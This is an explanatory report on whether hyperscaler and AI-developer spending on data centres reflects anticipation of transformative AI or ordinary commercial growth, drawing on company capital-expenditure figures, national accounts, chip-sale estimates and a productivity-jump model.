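# Distinguishing anticipatory investment in transformative AI from ordinary commercial growth

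## What separates anticipation from ordinary growth

Anticipatory investment in transformative AI is spending that would be unprofitable if demand stayed at its present level or grew in the ordinary way, but that a company makes because it gives real weight to the chance that AI will transform the economy. Transformative AI would change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by automating most labour or greatly raising growth. Ordinary commercial growth is spending that present customers justify, or that demand would justify if it grew as it has for other successful technologies. Economists and forecasters want to know how much of today's AI spending is anticipatory.

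*The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5% of national output in the third quarter of 2026, about double its 2009–2024 average. Most spending on AI infrastructure comes from five "hyperscalers", the largest owners of data centres: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They use some of the computing power themselves and rent out much of the rest, including to frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models) such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

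A data centre's chips, power contract and entry in the accounts are the same whatever the company's reason for building it. The company may already have customers waiting, or it may expect sales to keep growing or transformative AI to arrive. It may also be keeping up with rivals or overestimating how much it can sell.

### Four reasons to build

If a company is investing to meet present demand, its customers already want more computing power than it can supply. New capacity should fill as soon as it opens, customers should sign before construction ends, and spending should fall soon after orders do. Amazon argues that present demand explains its own spending. In Amazon's 2026 shareholder letter, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that the company was not investing about $200 billion that year "on a hunch", and that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of what its cloud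 business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), would build. Later that year, Jassy said 2026 capacity was sold out, 2027 was largely sold out and "a good chunk" of 2028 was gone, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*.

But the only customer Jassy names in his letter as an example of these commitments is OpenAI, at over $100 billion. A developer that commits to buying so much computing power is making its own guess about the future, so what Amazon books as demand may be OpenAI's anticipation. The orders largely explain why Amazon is investing, but not why OpenAI is making such large commitments.

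Even a company that expects only ordinary growth has to build before its customers arrive, because construction is slow. AWS pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers, according to the letter, and *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon has planned its capital spending eight to ten quarters ahead. Building ahead of demand is therefore not evidence that a company believes in transformative AI. Under ordinary growth, we should expect a company to build about as far ahead as construction takes, forecast sales in line with its recent record, and cut budgets when sales disappoint.

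Jassy's forecast of October 2026 fits that pattern. *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (Bishop, 2026) reports that AWS's quarterly revenue had just grown 39% from a year earlier, to $46 billion, and that Jassy expected growth above 40% in both 2027 and 2028. It is arguable whether that still counts as ordinary, since two such years would nearly double a business already selling at a rate of $184 billion a year. Someone who expects transformative AI could make the same forecast as someone who merely thinks the cloud business is very good.

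Anticipation should show where a company's plans go beyond what its expected sales justify. The company would build more capacity than its own sales forecasts could fill. It would put a large share of its computing power into experiments and training ("R&D compute"), leaving less for inference, which is running a finished model to answer users or do tasks. It would also revise its budget in response to news about what AI can do, even without new information about sales.

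Rivalry and over-optimism can lead companies to put up the same buildings without expecting transformative AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026) discuss both in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* as reasons why investment might overstate the real gains from AI. Managers can all be too optimistic at once, as they were in the late 1990s, when telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than customers then needed. Or the market may be a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. Each company then invests as though it might win, and their combined investment exceeds what the market can repay, even though each plan looks sensible alone. Signs of a race would be companies raising their budgets when a competitor announces a bigger one, and sales forecasts that cannot all come true.

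Over-optimism is an awkward category because a company can be over-optimistic about either transformative AI or ordinary demand. A company that wrongly expects transformative AI is still anticipating it, so over-optimism is an alternative to anticipation only when the company has overestimated ordinary demand. Races are similarly ambiguous, because companies can race to win cloud customers or to build transformative AI first.

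One company can also have several motives at once. On Meta's October 2025 earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg said that estimates of when superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) would arrive ranged from a few years to seven or more (MarketBeat, 2025). He wanted to build capacity early so that Meta would be "prepared for the most optimistic cases". If superintelligence took longer, he said, Meta would use the extra computing power in its core business, which could profitably use much more than it had. In July 2026 the company gave the commercial reason first, telling investors that AI was already "accelerating every major part of our core business" (Meta, 2026).

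If we take this account at face value, much of that capacity is ordinary growth, because Meta's existing business would eventually pay for it. The prospect of superintelligence explains only why Meta wants the capacity now, and building it early adds cost.

### What a data centre has to earn

Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. These assets depreciate, meaning they lose value each year as they wear out or better ones appear. Investors also require a return for tying up their money in something risky. The user cost of capital is the sum of depreciation and this required return, and it is the amount an asset must earn in a year to be worth owning.

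Wachter and Wachter assume 25% depreciation for AI equipment and a required return of 15% after inflation. On those figures, $100 million of chips must earn $40 million in the first year, after running costs. In the second year the chips are worth $75 million and must earn $30 million, and both amounts keep falling by a quarter each year. The net present value of the purchase is the value today of all those earnings, discounted at 15% a year because later money is worth less, minus the price. The earnings are worth $100 million today, so the net present value is zero and the buyer earns exactly the required return.

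Now some invented numbers. Suppose ordinary growth in demand would bring in only $32 million in the first year. The chips are then worth $80 million and the purchase loses $20 million. Suppose also that if transformative AI arrived, the same chips would earn $112 million in the first year and be worth $280 million. A buyer who gives transformative AI a 10% chance values them at

0.9 × $80 million + 0.1 × $280 million = $100 million,

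and breaks even. This purchase is anticipatory by the definition above. Yet the buyer thinks transformative AI will probably *not* come, or not in time for these chips.

The result depends heavily on the assumed user cost. *the biggest bet in history*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, uses the same 25% and 15% but also tries 15% and 8%, where the 15% depreciation rate is in line with resale prices for used chips. At the lower rates, $100 million of chips need earn only $23 million in the first year, so a buyer expecting $32 million makes a good profit without anticipating transformative AI. Amazon depreciates its chips and servers over five to six years, or 17% to 20% a year, which is between the two assumptions. Its data-centre buildings last more than thirty years, so a full calculation would treat them separately. An outsider who does not know how long a company assumes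 its chips will last can easily mistake an ordinary purchase for an anticipatory one.

By the same calculation, Meta's head start would have cost up to $40 million for every $100 million spent on chips if they sat idle for a year, and less if Meta used them to sell advertising in the meantime.

The return investors require is the real interest rate, meaning the interest rate minus expected inflation, plus payment for risk. If a safe government bond pays 5% and people expect 2% inflation, the real rate is 3%, so a required return of 15% after inflation includes 12 points for risk. When real rates rise, future income is worth less today, so fewer data centres break even.

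### Spending as a signal and as a cause

Forecasters care about motive because the people who approve these budgets see order books, unreleased models and internal projections that outsiders do not. Inferring beliefs from what people pay for is called revealed preference. *The biggest bet in history* makes a bold inference of this kind, arguing that because the hyperscalers have committed real money and not just talked, they must believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) and believe it is close. The investor David Cahn wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* in 2025 that only AGI could justify the investments then being considered. Cahn imagined a "market-implied" probability of AGI, inferred from total data-centre spending, and compared it with a "science-implied" probability based on researchers' reasoning. Cahn's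 view that progress was tapering off has held up poorly, but the distinction between the two probabilities is still useful.

The market-implied figure is a probability of AGI only if the money is being invested for AGI. The LessWrong essay mentions another possible explanation in passing, that all the hyperscalers know someone will lose and each hopes it will be someone else. The buyer in the example above also broke even at a 10% chance, so a buyer could invest without believing that AGI will arrive soon.

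A company's spending can also understate how strongly its leaders expect transformative AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in an early 2026 interview that he had a hunch, at about even odds, that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years. Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying as much computing power as it could get. Amodei replied that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion, but if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of computing power on that basis and revenue came to $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. His doubts were mostly about how fast customers would start paying, and much less about the technology. Anthropic therefore buys much less computing power than Amodei's expectations about the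 technology alone would suggest, and an outsider who inferred those expectations from its budget would guess too low.

Spending also speeds AI up, whatever the motive. Amodei says that a developer fixes its supply of computing power a year or two ahead, and how much of it then goes to customers depends on demand. If demand is lower than the developer planned for, more of the data centre goes to research, and the company loses money while training stronger models. A data centre built out of fear of a rival can therefore still bring transformative AI closer. Cahn doubts that spending always speeds AI up, because with so much money and talent going into scaled-up language models, the field may neglect the scientific ideas that AGI turns out to need.

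A forecaster projecting how much computing power researchers will have can count every data centre, but one inferring when executives expect transformative AI should count only the investment made in anticipation of it. Executives may expect transformative AI soon partly because they know how much computing power is coming, so a forecaster who adjusts once for the data centres and again for the executives' confidence may count some of the same evidence twice.

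### Whose expectations

"What the market expects" combines the expectations of groups with very different stakes. Frontier developers know the most about coming models, and their expectations show in how they divide their computing power, whom they hire and what they tell investors. They also have the most to gain from sounding confident while raising money. Capital expenditure mostly reflects the expectations of hyperscalers, and a hyperscaler that rents computing power to developers can invest without expecting transformative AI, as long as it believes they will pay.

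A lender gets back only the loan and the interest, however rich AI makes the borrower, so its main concern is default. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes one way a data centre could default, in which its financing assumes many years of heavy use, but newer chips arrive sooner and the debt outlasts the equipment's useful life. The paper compares this with telecoms fibre, which proved useful in the end but often too late for the people who had financed it. Willingness to lend is therefore poor evidence about superintelligence, though it is good evidence that someone trusts the tenant's contract.

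Shareholders gain from a boom, but share prices follow expected profits, including near-term ones. Bishop reported that Amazon's shares fell more than 7% in after-hours trading on the day it announced its cloud business's fastest growth in nearly five years and earnings below analysts' estimates. Over the long run, too, profits can be a poor guide to how much AI transforms the economy. AI could transform it while competition passed nearly all the gains to customers, or it could make a few companies very rich and leave the rest of the economy much as it was.

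*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at US government bonds because their payments do not depend on any AI company's profits. Investors who expect to be much richer in future have less use for an extra dollar then, so they should demand a higher real interest rate before they will save. But real rates reflect more than expected growth. Andrews and Farboodi define transformative AI by its large and sustained impact on living standards, and they include the risk of human extinction. People who doubt they will be alive also save less, which pushes real rates up as hopes of growth do, while uncertainty about the future can make people save more and push rates down. Bond prices also combine the views of many investors, few of whom know what AI developers know.

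### How far evidence can move the odds

Much of what people cite about AI spending is weak evidence, however large the numbers, because it would be about as likely under ordinary growth as under anticipation. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if anticipation explains the spending by the probability of seeing it if ordinary growth does. Multiplying the prior odds of anticipation over ordinary growth by this ratio gives the updated odds. All the probabilities that follow are invented.

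If anticipation initially has a 30% chance of explaining a company's spending and ordinary growth has a 70% chance, a doubling of capital expenditure changes those chances little, because booming sales could also explain it. If the doubling has a probability of 0.9 under anticipation and 0.7 under ordinary growth, it is about 1.3 times as likely under anticipation, and the 30% rises only to about 36%. It would be stronger evidence if a developer turned paying customers away for a year to keep most of its computing power for research, since a company that only wants to grow its sales would be unlikely to do that. If this has a probability of 0.8 under anticipation and 0.2 under ordinary growth, it is four times as likely under anticipation, and the original 30% rises to about 63%.

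Five independent pieces of evidence, each as weak as the doubled budget, would together raise a 30% probability to about 60%. But when five hyperscalers raise their budgets to serve the same few developers, the increases are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

Adding rivalry as a third explanation makes it harder to reach a firm answer. Suppose anticipation starts at 30%, ordinary growth at 40% and rivalry at 30%, and that a company racing for market share and one expecting transformative AI each have a 0.8 probability of reserving computing power for research. The developer that turned its customers away then raises both anticipation and rivalry from 30% to only about 43%. Separating those two would require evidence of something a company only racing for market share would be unlikely to do, such as keeping up its research spending after its rivals had cut theirs.

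## Measuring AI spending in company and national accounts

Nobody publishes an official figure for "AI spending". The figures people quote usually come from company accounts, government investment statistics, tallies of the money private AI companies raise, or estimates of how many AI chips manufacturers have sold. These sources overlap, and each leaves something out.

### What the hyperscalers report

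Company accounts are the most detailed source. Every American public company files a yearly cash-flow statement showing what it paid for property and equipment. This amount is the usual measure of capital expenditure, though accounting rules do not define the term and companies differ in what they add to it. Wachter and Wachter collected the figures for the five hyperscalers from 2022 to 2025. The 2026 column below gives the companies' guidance, which is what managers had forecast to investors by the end of October.

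| $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 90–95 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 810–835 |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the guidance for the first four companies, and *Oracle Q1 Results* (Holloway, 2026) gives Oracle's. Oracle's figure covers June 2026 to May 2027, so the 2026 total is approximate, but it is more than double the total for 2025. Most of that money has already been spent. By Fitzgerald's count, the first four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. That leaves $205–225 billion for the last quarter, close to the $210 billion they spent in the third. In January, they had expected to spend about $640 billion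 over the whole year.

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published at the end of October, gives a similar-looking total of $828 billion. That total leaves out Oracle and includes up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI but also builds rockets and satellites. SpaceX's AI business accounted for $7.7 billion of its $10.1 billion in capital expenditure in the first quarter of 2026, according to the filing that Wachter and Wachter cite.

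Capital expenditure is in one respect a better measure of what companies are doing than profit, because it doesn't depend on how long managers assume equipment will last. A company pays for a server once but deducts the cost from its profits over the server's assumed life, which managers choose. Microsoft and Alphabet have lengthened it from four years to six, and Meta from four to five and a half. Amazon went from three to six and then moved some of its equipment back to five. Wachter and Wachter estimate the combined effect on the four companies' yearly depreciation at more than $10 billion, though the changes did not affect the cash paid for the servers.

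The measure also leaves out a lot of AI spending, including researchers' salaries, electricity and rented computing power. When a developer such as Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Anthropic records the rent as a running cost, and the chips appear once, in Amazon's capital expenditure.

### National statistics and funding totals

American investment statistics have no category for AI, so estimates of AI investment depend heavily on which categories are counted. Kalyani and Li (2026) report in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* that information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction made up a third of all business investment in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since 1947. That third includes ordinary purchases such as an accountancy firm's new laptops and payroll software. Data-centre construction alone, the part easiest to attribute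 to AI, made up only 1%. But about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre is the equipment inside, which statisticians record in the same broad category as the laptops. Wachter and Wachter's five-company total was 7% of private investment in 2025, a slightly wider category than business investment because it includes housing.

Private funding totals add up what investors put into unlisted companies. They measure money raised, which a company may spend over several years or not at all. Lambda, a small data-centre operator, announced a $1.5 billion funding round in November 2025, while Wachter and Wachter estimate its capital expenditure for all of 2025 at about $1 billion. Funding totals also overlap with hyperscalers' accounts. Suppose investors give a developer $10 billion, the developer pays it to Amazon for computing power, and Amazon spends it on chips. Adding the funding round to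 Amazon's capital expenditure would count the same $10 billion twice.

### Which dollars are AI dollars

The attribution problem is the difficulty of deciding which spending counts as AI spending and what motivated it. Even the first question is hard to answer. When Amazon first announced its plan to spend $200 billion in 2026, it listed robotics and low-orbit satellites alongside AI and chips. By Fitzgerald's figures, AWS accounted for $51 billion, or about 65%, of the company's $79 billion in third-quarter spending, leaving $28 billion for warehouses and everything else Amazon builds. AWS also sells a lot of storage and ordinary computing to customers who may have no interest in AI. Alphabet says the vast majority of its capital expenditure supports its AI investments, but its servers also run web search, which used machine learning long before chatbots existed.

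Leases cause a different problem, because a company can use a data centre without buying one. Under a finance lease, the tenant accounts for a building or machine roughly as if it had bought it on credit. Wachter and Wachter find that Microsoft includes some of these leases in its reported spending, Meta adds its repayments on them, and Amazon leaves them out. Meta's repayments were small in 2025, at $2.5 billion on top of $69.7 billion of purchases. Leases that have been signed but have not started leave a much larger gap. Microsoft had $197 billion of them in March 2026, mostly for data centres, up from $93 billion nine months earlier. Meta is using another arrangement for data centres in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It will provide 20% of the money and rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029, so others will invest about $33 billion in construction for Meta's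 use.

Comparing a company's financial year with a calendar year can badly distort growth rates. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so the $65 billion in the table covers July 2024 to June 2025, while Wachter and Wachter's $175 billion forecast for 2026 covers the calendar year. Using these two figures skips the second half of 2025 and makes Microsoft's spending appear to rise by about 170%. The quarterly figures in the paper's appendix imply that Microsoft spent about $83 billion in calendar 2025, which makes the forecast increase about 110%.

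Some spending does not appear in the five companies' accounts. Specialist data-centre owners such as CoreWeave, often called "neoclouds", buy chips and sell the computing power to hyperscalers and developers. CoreWeave treats its contracts as services, so a hyperscaler that buys from it records a running cost and CoreWeave records the capital expenditure. Adding CoreWeave's capital expenditure to the five-company total therefore does not count any of it twice. Wachter and Wachter put the 2025 spending of xAI and four neoclouds at $38 billion in one place and $41 billion in another, though the company figures they list add up to $41 billion. Either total is about a tenth of what the hyperscalers spent.

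Other owners, including Applied Digital and Hut 8, lease out the data centre itself. If the tenant is a hyperscaler and treats the arrangement as a finance lease, the same building can appear in both companies' accounts. An analyst has to check each contract to avoid counting the building twice.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Analysts who cannot separate AI spending directly often subtract what companies were spending before the boom. The result depends heavily on how much of that earlier spending they count as non-AI. In the table below, the first row subtracts nothing. The second treats half of the 2022 total, $77.5 billion, as non-AI spending that continues every year, and the third treats all $155 billion that way. The 2026 figures start from Wachter and Wachter's forecast of $755 billion, which is older and lower than the October guidance but defined more like their figures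 for earlier years.

| "AI spending", $ billions | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | 2026 (forecast) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract nothing | 226 | 381 | 69% | 755 | 98% |
| Subtract half of 2022 | 148.5 | 303.5 | 104% | 677.5 | 123% |
| Subtract all of 2022 | 71 | 226 | 218% | 600 | 165% |

The same accounts can show AI spending growing by 69% or 218% in 2025, and growth speeding up or slowing down in 2026, depending on whether the analyst subtracts the whole 2022 level. The dollar increase from 2024 to 2025 is $155 billion in every row, so it is safer to quote than any of the percentages.

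A fixed baseline also assumes that without AI these companies would have stopped growing in 2022. If their ordinary business would have needed 10% more investment each year, AI spending was only $38 billion in 2024 and $175 billion in 2025, a more than fourfold increase. Wachter and Wachter subtract nothing from the spending when they use it to estimate companies' expectations, and they note that removing non-AI spending from the 2022 level would make their estimate larger.

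### Counting chips instead of dollars

Estimates of AI chip sales offer a partial check on these figures because they exclude spending on things like warehouses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimates sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the estimates draw on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' research and press coverage. Since the chips differ in computing power, Epoch converts them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that was the standard for AI work in 2023. When the database opened, the world's stock had passed 15 million H100 equivalents.

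Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents matters because a count alone would understate growth in computing power. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* found that shipments of the AI chips Broadcom makes with Google rose by about 65% in number but doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Epoch AI's growth rates for computing power differ between newly sold chips and the total stock. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The longer period includes 2023, when Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold. The early rates are the least certain because the database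 covers only Nvidia in 2022, adding Google in 2023 and the other companies in 2024, as Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes.

The amount of work the chips can do has grown even faster. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Higher prices for chips and buildings cannot account for the whole rise in spending, because new computing power, as estimated from chips, has grown by about 150% a year since 2024, faster than the hyperscalers' capital expenditure. Some parts have become more expensive, though. Memory rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63% by the spring of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

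But the two kinds of evidence conflict for 2023. The five companies' combined capital expenditure fell slightly that year, from $155 billion to $150 billion, so a baseline set at the 2022 level gives AI spending of minus $5 billion, even though sales of AI computing power surged. Amazon cut its spending by $11 billion, while the other four together spent $6 billion more. Most likely, companies were buying AI chips with money they had previously spent on other things. The chip sales suggest that the boom had already affected investment decisions in 2023 in ways the totals did not show, although Wachter and Wachter read the flat total as a sign that it had not.

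Counting chips also reveals equipment that company accounts miss. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of AI computing capacity in the three months to August 2026, according to 龙, in *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report of the company's results call. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build. At that rate, the quarter's deliveries would cost about $32 billion, or a third of Oracle's guidance for the whole year. Oracle had probably paid for some of this capacity earlier, but some customers buy their own chips and install them in Oracle's data centres, and those chips never enter Oracle's capital expenditure. Wachter and Wachter estimate that at the busiest point of construction, the actual amount of computing equipment could be 1.3 to 2 times what Oracle reports.

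Converting dollars to gigawatts is much less reliable than converting gigawatts to dollars. Wachter and Wachter use $12.5 billion per gigawatt, a third of Epoch's figure. The hyperscalers' 2025 spending would have built 30 gigawatts of data centres at Wachter and Wachter's price and 10 at Epoch's.

### Railways, telecoms and shares of GDP

To compare the AI boom with earlier ones, economists divide investment by GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year. Wachter and Wachter put the five hyperscalers' spending at 0.6% of American GDP in 2022 and 1.2% in 2025, with a forecast of 2.4% for 2026. They put the peak of the telecoms boom in the late 1990s at about 1.5%. The October guidance would raise the 2026 forecast to about 2.6%.

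Klein's figure of 2.5% for the third quarter of 2026 counts all American businesses' spending on equipment and data-centre buildings, whether or not AI was the reason for it, so it is weaker confirmation than it seems. Judging by the figure's earlier average, roughly half of that spending would happen in a normal year.

The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh gives a higher figure. He estimates that AI infrastructure will take $10.3 trillion of investment through 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year, as reported in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026). Most of that spending is still a forecast. A chart by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the same 3.6% with 2.2% for railways, 1.1% for telecoms and 0.5% for electrification, and labels all of them peaks. Peck labels them yearly averages, which fits the arithmetic better. If the count starts in 2025, $10.3 trillion is about $1.3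 trillion a year, or around 3.6% of expected GDP over the period. The use of averages would also explain why telecoms is 1.1% here but 1.5% in Wachter and Wachter, who give the peak.

All the shares based on company accounts also overstate how much of the American economy goes into AI, because they divide the hyperscalers' worldwide spending by American GDP. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report Epoch AI's estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. If the hyperscalers' spending followed the same pattern, the 2.6% share for 2026 would fall to about 1.9%. The right correction is probably smaller, since the chips that went elsewhere include those that Chinese companies bought for themselves.

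AI investment in 2026 is above the telecoms peak with or without the correction. Whether it has also passed the railways' 2.2% depends on the correction. The claim that AI investment is far larger than every earlier boom holds only if it includes money that companies have not yet spent.

Shares of GDP also don't show how quickly the equipment loses value. Rails last for decades, so railway spending left more behind than the same share of GDP spent on AI does. At Wachter and Wachter's 25% depreciation rate, and with their estimate of the equipment the five companies had in 2022, about $172 billion of the $381 billion the companies spent in 2025 only made up for lost value.

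### Has AI spending driven American growth?

Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of America's 2.2% economic growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, or a little over 0.4 percentage points. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, argues that AI investment contributed little to growth that year, according to Tech Newsday's *Analysts push back on claims AI is driving the economy* (2026).

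Much of the disagreement over AI's contribution to GDP is about imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add investment and then subtract imports. If a company buys $100 million of servers, including $80 million of imported parts, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $20 million. Goldman's economists point out that foreign factories make much of the hardware in American data centres, so part of its value counts towards other countries' GDP. AI's contribution therefore looks much larger in estimates that count investment without subtracting imports.

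Subtracting imports is right when measuring the effect of AI spending on the American economy. Imports should not be subtracted when judging what the companies expect, because Amazon risks the same amount on a server whether it is made in Texas or Taiwan.

### What totals can and cannot show

The accounting problems are too small to explain the increase in spending. The five hyperscalers spent $231 billion more in 2025 than in 2023, and including leases and neoclouds would mostly raise that figure. In these totals, spending accelerates in 2024, but chip sales show the shift towards AI a year earlier. Even with xAI and the four neoclouds included, the five hyperscalers account for about 90% of the combined 2025 total, so a forecaster asking why the money is being spent mostly needs to understand the decisions of five companies.

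Spending totals don't show why companies invest, even if AI spending is perfectly separated from other spending. Changes in the totals can also reflect prices or supply delays rather than changed expectations about AI. In April 2026 Meta raised its spending guidance by $10 billion and said the main reason was more expensive components. In October Microsoft lowered its guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. That same week, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

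## What the scale of spending implies about firms' expectations

If we assume that companies are not knowingly losing money, we can infer something about their expectations from how much they spend. We work out what would have to be true for the spending to break even, and assume the companies expect that. Wachter and Wachter built a model in June 2026 to do this for the hyperscalers. Cahn and others go further and argue that the spending makes sense only to someone who expects AGI. By contrast, a model from Epoch AI implies that investors who were confident of wide automation should be spending many times more than they are.

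### The productivity gain that would repay the spending

Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's yearly output (Y) depends on its capital (K), meaning its equipment and buildings, and on its productivity (z), meaning whatever lets the same capital earn more:

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

The exponent α is capital's share of income, which they set at one third. Doubling both z and K doubles output, but doubling K alone raises it by only 26%, so each extra dollar of equipment adds less than the one before. A company should keep buying until the last dollar of equipment earns just its user cost. At 25% depreciation and a 15% required return, that is 40 cents a year. The best amount of capital is then

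K* = z × [α / (r + δ)]^(1/(1−α))

where r is the required return and δ is the depreciation rate. If neither changes, the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity, so a company whose productivity doubles wants twice as much equipment. Wachter and Wachter run this backwards and use the growth in equipment to infer the growth in productivity.

Wachter and Wachter first estimate how much capital the hyperscalers had before the boom. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, which the paper assumes only replaced what wore out that year. At 25% depreciation, that implies $620 billion of capital. Actual and forecast spending for 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion. In the model, all of this spending results from a single jump in AI productivity before 2024, and the companies can buy all the extra capital they want in the first year.

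If the jump multiplied productivity by J, the companies would spend $155 billion on replacements in the first year and $620 billion × (J − 1) on expansion. They would then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Setting the total equal to $2,452 billion gives

J = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.69.

The AI sector would therefore have to become about 2.7 times as productive (J = 2.7) for the spending to break even. This figure does not depend on the required return, provided that return stayed the same throughout. If enthusiasm for AI had lowered it from 15% to 10%, companies would want 22% more equipment even with no gain in productivity, and J would be only 2.2.

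J depends just as much on other inputs. Three quarters of the $2,452 billion was a forecast, and the largest item, $1,090 billion for 2027, is Wachter and Wachter's estimate, because no company had published a forecast for that year. They based Amazon's part of it partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments to use its chips, so the figure already reflects the developers' expectations. If spending in 2027 only matched their forecast for 2026, J would be 2.4. At 15% depreciation it would be 2.2. If half of the 2022 spending was unrelated to AI and continued every year, removing it would raise J to 4.4.

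The companies' spending also rose every year, so less of the equipment will have worn out by the end of 2027 than if they had bought it all at the start. Adding up the purchases year by year gives about $2.16 trillion of capital, 3.5 times the 2022 level. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that later spending would make their estimate larger.

They also repeat the calculation for each company.

| Company | Spending in 2022, $ billions | Spending in 2024–27, $ billions | Productivity must rise |
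|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0-fold |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5-fold |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1-fold |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6-fold |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1-fold |
| All five | 155 | 2,452 | 2.7-fold |

Amazon's figure in the table is low partly because it was already spending heavily on warehouses in 2022, and Oracle's is high because it was spending very little then. The table therefore doesn't rank the companies by how strongly they believe in AI.

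### Further jumps

Wachter and Wachter find that, with no further jumps, a 2.7-fold rise adds about 5% to American GDP by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points of growth a year, because the AI sector starts at only about 3% of the economy. In their model, all the spending through 2027 can therefore break even without an industrial revolution.

They get larger effects by adding more jumps of the same size. They assume a 50% chance of a jump in 2029 and a 50% chance of one in 2030, which gives three scenarios.

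| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain at that probability, and they cite the very wide range of published AGI forecasts in support. The investment data determine only the size of the first jump, not the probabilities, so the table is not evidence that hyperscalers see a 75% chance of at least one more jump.

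Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of a jump in the years after 2030. In May 2026 the large American companies in the S&P 500 were paying yearly dividends worth 1.06% of their share prices. Wachter and Wachter put shareholders' required return at about 8% after inflation, so the other 7% has to come from growing dividends. A 2.69-fold jump adds 169%, so a 4% chance of one each year gives average growth of about 7%. At that rate a jump comes once every 25 years on average, and in 44% of their simulations none comes in the first 20 years.

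This 4% depends heavily on the assumption that dividends grow only because of jumps in AI productivity. If dividends would have grown by 2% a year anyway, the chance falls to about 3%. If shareholders also required a return of only 6%, it would be below 2%. The estimate also reflects the expectations of shareholders across the whole market, who may know much less about AI than the executives who approve data centres.

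### Has the jump happened, or might it happen?

If AI productivity has already jumped, present customers can repay the spending, and it counts as ordinary commercial growth. Wachter and Wachter attribute the 2024–27 spending entirely to a jump of this kind by assuming that, until 2028, companies see almost no chance of another. But in their model companies also want more capital when a jump *might* come, because they have to buy the equipment before they find out. A chance p of a J-fold jump next year multiplies desired capital by

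[(1 − p) + p × J^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)).

If companies see a 50% chance of another 2.69-fold jump in productivity, the capital they want rises by 78%, from $1.67 trillion to $2.97 trillion, before productivity changes. With α at one third and J as the size of the jump, J^(1−α) is 1.93. The average of 1 and 1.93 is 1.47, and raising that to the power 1.5 gives 1.78. In the version of the model without delays, the companies spend $1.715 trillion in 2028. Of that, $417 billion replaces worn-out equipment, and the remaining $1.3 trillion or so is anticipatory investment.

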